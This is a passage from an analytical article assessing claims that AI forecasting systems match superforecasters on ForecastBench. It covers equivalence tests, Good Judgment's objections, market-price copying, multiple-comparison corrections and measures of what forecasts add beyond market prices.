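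2. Test whether the data rule out the AI being worse by more than the margin.
3. Test whether they rule out the AI being better by more than the margin.
4. Conclude that the two are practically equal only if both tests are significant.

At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. Here the interval runs from 0.016 worse to 0.025 better for Cassi's system, so the system would fail the test with a margin of 0.01 or even 0.02. Someone who only wants to know whether the AI is at least nearly as good can skip step 3. With a margin of 0.01, step 2 alone gives a p-value of about 0.12, which still isn't significant.

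If the superforecasters and the AI were exactly equal, the standard error would have to be about 0.0034 to give an 80% chance of passing the full test with a margin of 0.01. That would take roughly 13 times as much data on both sides, or about 750 resolved market questions for the superforecasters instead of 57. Far fewer might be enough if humans and AI answered the same questions, because much of the noise would cancel.

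FRI's announcement doesn't give a margin within which performance counts as equal. Wilson reports a near-tie between bots and professionals in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, but that result would support a claim of equality only if the margin were more than 5 points.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputed the claim eight days later in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are about facts that FRI also acknowledges.

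The first is that FRI compared systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. This makes the comparison indirect, though superforecasters haven't necessarily improved since then. For market questions, the comparison also assumes that beating the market by a given amount is as hard in 2026 as it was in 2024. If markets have become more accurate, the same lead now requires more skill, and the adjustment underrates the newer AI systems.

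Good Judgment also says the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally work. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the participants see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through the nine days. But each superforecaster was given 20 questions to answer individually, and each question received only eight forecasts on average. Good Judgment says even its basic projects typically use 16 or more people.

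Its objections to the questions are harder to weigh. AI developers now know the templates and sources for the dataset questions, so they can tailor systems to those questions. Some market questions also resemble dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The benchmark therefore measures a narrower kind of forecasting, but the AI systems' accuracy on such questions is still real.

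The remaining objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. Bastani and colleagues had already found this in GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with market prices. The model gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts were typically within half a percentage point of the price.

In a Financial Times test cited by Good Judgment, an AI forecast US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 about as well as the market did. According to its output, the AI relied heavily on market-based sources. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for example in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market price was in the low 90s. But a correct forecast like that one beats the market's Brier score on the decision by less than 0.01, and the US central bank normally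 makes only eight of these decisions a year.

FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would answer the objection about the 2024 data, but it doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, still citing the July announcement as evidence.

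Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest in which humans and AI systems can update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers. Such a contest would compare them directly, and organisers could decide in advance how small a difference in scores would count as a match.

### How many entries beat the market price?

Matching superforecasters is different from beating the market. Dominus tested whether forecasters beat the market, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, and analysed 527 entries that each covered at least 50 such questions. One entry is the superforecasters' median, and many others are versions of the same model with different prompts.

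For each entry, Dominus resampled the questions 2,000 times and calculated how often the entry's average adjusted score fell above or below zero. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

The adjustment uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price entrants saw, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe it as a comparison with the price they saw. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Someone who copied the older price would therefore do 0.0076 worse than the benchmark's zero point, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw.

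Dominus also calculated the index that someone would get just by copying a price:

| Forecast | Adjusted score | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price they were given. FRI's own test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. With the price, their median was 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

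An entry can stay close to the market price without copying it. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often give nearly the same answer. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one mentioned using them.

The absence of significant winners doesn't prove that no entry can beat the market, just as a high p-value doesn't prove parity. If only one entry has a real advantage, it needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to remain significant after the correction. With a standard error of 0.009, that requires an adjusted score of about −0.033, which means cutting the market's Brier score by over 40%. The test could easily miss a smaller but valuable advantage.

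### Two results without a correction

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need a correction for 527 tests because others had already singled them out. FRI had named Cassi's system in July, and Good Judgment had named the superforecasters in its reply.

The argument works for the superforecasters. Researchers chose them as a comparison group in 2024, before any of the questions had resolved, and would have reported their score whether it was good or bad. Their result is moderately strong evidence that they beat the market on those questions. But it is based on 57 questions from one round, some of which may be related, and the 95% interval for their adjusted score, −0.0354 to −0.0016, almost reaches zero.

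The argument is circular for Cassi's system. FRI named the system because it ranked first on market questions, and the August analysis includes the results that gave it that rank. Testing a winner on much the same data used to pick it brings back the winner's curse, even if someone else did the picking.

Dominus's analysis leaves 90 entries that might be as good as the market. If all 90 had exactly the market's accuracy and independent errors, the luckiest would on average beat the market by about 2.5 standard errors, which matches the lead Cassi's system had.

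Its lead may still reflect skill, since it has also placed well in Metaculus's contests. A fair test of whether it beats the market would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement, or forecasts from later rounds.

### Measuring what a forecaster adds to the price

A forecaster can be very accurate without adding any information to the market price. Subtracting the market's score from each entrant's score doesn't reveal this, because the ranking stays the same when everyone answers the same questions. For example, if the market scores 0.07 and two entrants score 0.10 and 0.11, their adjusted scores are 0.03 and 0.04. An entrant that copies the price can still rank near the top.

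Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tested other measures on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Its authors develop forecasting systems. One approach is to combine the price and the forecast in a single prediction:

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds from the price) + c × (log odds from the forecast)

If c is zero, the forecast adds nothing once the price is known. But c is very noisy, especially when the forecast closely follows the price. When the researchers split each round's questions in half, entrants' rankings by c correlated at only 0.22 between the halves, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that ranking entrants by c with a reliability of 0.80 would take about seven times as many questions as a typical round provides.

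A second measure is how much the log score improves when the forecast is added to the price. It ranked individual entrants even less reliably, with a correlation of 0.09 between halves, but the researchers could use it for large groups after correcting for a bias. Adding even a useless forecast improves the fit to past data, by an average of 1/(2N) for N questions, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50.

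After this correction, AI models improved the log score by an average of 0.0012 per forecast, which raises the typical probability given to what happened by about 0.1%. The 23 superforecasters who answered enough market questions improved the log score by 0.091, which raises that probability by about 10%. Newer models did not improve the score more than older ones did.

The human figure needs caution. On the same 56 questions, humans and models differed by 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The superforecasters may also have benefited from newer information. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on these questions, while Dominus gives 0.100 on nearly the same set, probably because Dominus used a newer price. People still forecasting up to the due date could use ten days of news that the older price didn't reflect. But the superforecasters beat the newer price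 too.

The AI figure mostly describes general-purpose models with simple prompts, many without access to news. Specialised systems that search for information, such as Cassi's, added slightly more, an average of 0.0040. This advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the best round, so it is weak evidence that searching helps a system improve on the market price.

### Other comparisons

Prophet Arena is another live benchmark that compares AI forecasts with market prices. It uses an item response model to give less weight to questions that don't separate good forecasters from poor ones. Unlike subtracting the market's score, this weighting can change the ranking. However, a question can separate forecasters well even if the market price already reflects everything they know.

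Earlier claims that AI had matched humans came mostly from tests on past events. Metaculus distrusts these claims, partly because information about the outcomes can leak into the AI's forecasts. In one test on 177 questions, an AI had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities, but not the crowd's, with a formula that corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious. Without that adjustment, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another system scored 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved.

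ForecastBench's results also apply only to ordinary yes-or-no questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Humans and machines have both made poor forecasts about AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it went on to solve one.
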